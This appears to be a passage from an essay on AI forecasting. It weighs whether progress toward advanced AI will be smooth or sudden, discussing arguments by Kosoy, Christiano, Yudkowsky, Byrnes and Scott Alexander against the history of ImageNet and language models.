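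Whether having more projects makes progress much smoother depends on how unequal the projects are. If each of 25 projects contributes one unit of progress, give or take one, the total is 25 give or take 5, an uncertainty of 20 percent. With 2,500 such projects, the uncertainty falls to 2 percent. But if projects worth twice as much are always half as common, the largest of 25 projects contributes very roughly a third of the total, and the largest of 2,500 still contributes about an eighth. Kosoy believed that the impact of new ideas is distributed this way. If so, progress becomes smoother only slowly as the number of projects grows.

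The record since 2012 gives Christiano some support. AlexNet's gain on ImageNet equaled three to six years of earlier progress. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, the field was far larger, and the initial jump on Epoch AI's capabilities index equaled about nine months of progress. The measures are too different for a close comparison, and two cases are too few to establish a trend. The index also began to rise more than twice as fast, so although the jump was smaller, the change in slope was still large, as Kosoy's model would suggest.

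### The methods of 2006 with more compute

Yudkowsky also used these years to argue against a different kind of forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would transform the world. According to *Biological Anchors*, a later post by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra's report gave a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. She estimated how large a network would need to be to match the brain and how much compute it would take to train, then worked out when that much compute would be affordable. To account for better algorithms, she assumed that the compute needed for a given task halves every two to three years.

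Yudkowsky applied this assumption to the past. Halving every two to three years from 2006 to 2021 gives a factor of between 32 and 181, and he used about 50. Any achievement of 2021 should then be repeatable with the methods of 2006 and about 50 times the compute. Likewise, 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute should have been enough to play Go at a professional level with the techniques of 2006. He thought this was plainly false. His essay is a dialogue, and he left his imagined opponents' reply to this point blank because he could not guess it.

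Yudkowsky argued that in 2006 researchers had no standard way to turn more compute into better results. His example was the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The leading entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models, among them two-layer restricted Boltzmann machines. A researcher today would ask why the team didn't train one much larger model, but according to him, wider networks did not help much at the time and deeper ones did not work.

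For images, he overstated the difficulty. Cireşan's group set the MNIST record in 2010 by using a graphics card to train a network on distorted digits with plain backpropagation. Both techniques were available by 2006. On that task, at least, old methods and more compute were enough, which is about what one would expect from the forecast he was attacking.

His case was stronger for language. He estimated that pre-transformer networks should have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the compute. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at 8 to 29 times, even in small models. They estimated that all improvements between 2012 and 2023 together halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every 11 months. A fixed halving time of two to three years therefore described the period badly, mainly because it left out ideas whose value increases with the amount of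 compute.

Yudkowsky concluded that outsiders cannot predict when such changes will come. He thought a handful of leading neural network researchers might have foreseen the turn to large networks trained by gradient descent, but that everyone else should plan on no more than two years' warning. That is close to the 1.3 years that the crossing curves give for ImageNet. His argument is a reason to doubt precise dates, but it does not show that the next new idea will bring a jump. He also expected that scaling up the GPT design with the training methods of 2021 would soon bring little improvement beyond GPT-3. Language models have since improved much more than that, though partly through reinforcement learning, which he was not considering.

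### A new approach after language models

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the strongest current case for a jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that someone will eventually find a different, brain-like method that does. He expects that going from that method's first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 calendar years. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system with human-level ability.

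Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a nearly uniform learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million small units, whose design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. He concludes that a much more powerful learning method exists and that nobody has found it yet. Whether the cortex works this way is disputed, for example in the argument over rewired ferrets, and several readers objected that the brain is messier than a language model.

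Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely lie undiscovered for years and then appear suddenly, but he lists a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also points out that a valuable idea can be hard to find, as with famous mathematical problems that stay open for decades despite large prizes. He claims that language models will only ever help researchers as ordinary software tools do, which is doubtful now that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If AI can find proofs of that difficulty, it may also help find new learning methods, and the present approach might help produce the next one.

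He replies to Christiano that a brain-like system would get little notice until it could do something that language models cannot, and language models can already do a great deal. Most of the work would therefore happen while the method still looked irrelevant. After that, he sees nothing that would delay its progress for long. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player and very little to take far beyond it.

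The years before 2012 support Byrnes's point about attention, but not his point about speed. Conventional vision systems were good enough that few people cared about a method that did well on toys and digits. The vision field took from 1989 to 2012 to adopt convolutional networks, which still needed a great deal of work afterwards. Sixty teams entered the ImageNet contests of 2013 and 2014. If each spent only half a person-year, 30 person-years, the top of Byrnes's range, went into reducing the error on one benchmark from 16.4 to 6.7 percent. AlphaZero is also a favourable comparison for his case, because a board game has exact rules and supplies unlimited practice. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that language models needed a long series of improvements because they depend on data and compute, which a brain-like method would not. That may be true, but his case then rests on his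 theory of the brain, with little support from the history of AI.

Scott Alexander considers a new approach from the other direction. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is answering sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus, who think AGI needs something other than language models, and does not mention Byrnes. He argues that needing a new approach would not put AGI far off. His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that the next advance of the same size arrives within x years is

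x ÷ (T + x)

| Last advance of this size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 18% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 11% |

This rule is very rough, since it uses a single date and takes no account of the research. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and 2010. Applied in 2005, the rule would have given a 12 percent chance of another such advance within five years, or about 21 percent counting from the spread of backpropagation in the mid-1980s. Deep learning's advance did follow, and these odds were low but not low enough to discredit the rule. Alexander expects a shorter wait than the rule implies, because the number of researchers has grown so fast and AI will increasingly do research.

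He also points out that a lack of hardware would no longer delay a new method. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the leading laboratories now have the computers. Deep networks were delayed longer, since in 2006 there was neither a collection like ImageNet nor an easy way to program graphics cards. A comparable idea today could go from a small demonstration to a very large training run within months, so what used to be a faster rate of improvement would become more like a sudden jump. This is a better reason to expect a future jump than anything in the results of 2006 to 2012, because it is based on what has changed since then.

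Alexander does not expect a jump. He thinks laboratories will ignore new approaches for as long as scaling language models keeps working, then try the alternatives when it stops, and that progress will continue from the same point at the same rate. But progress in image recognition sped up after 2012, when the share of errors removed each year roughly quadrupled. And if the large laboratories do ignore the alternatives until they need them, small groups will be developing those methods with few people watching, just as few people were watching Hinton's and LeCun's groups in 2006.
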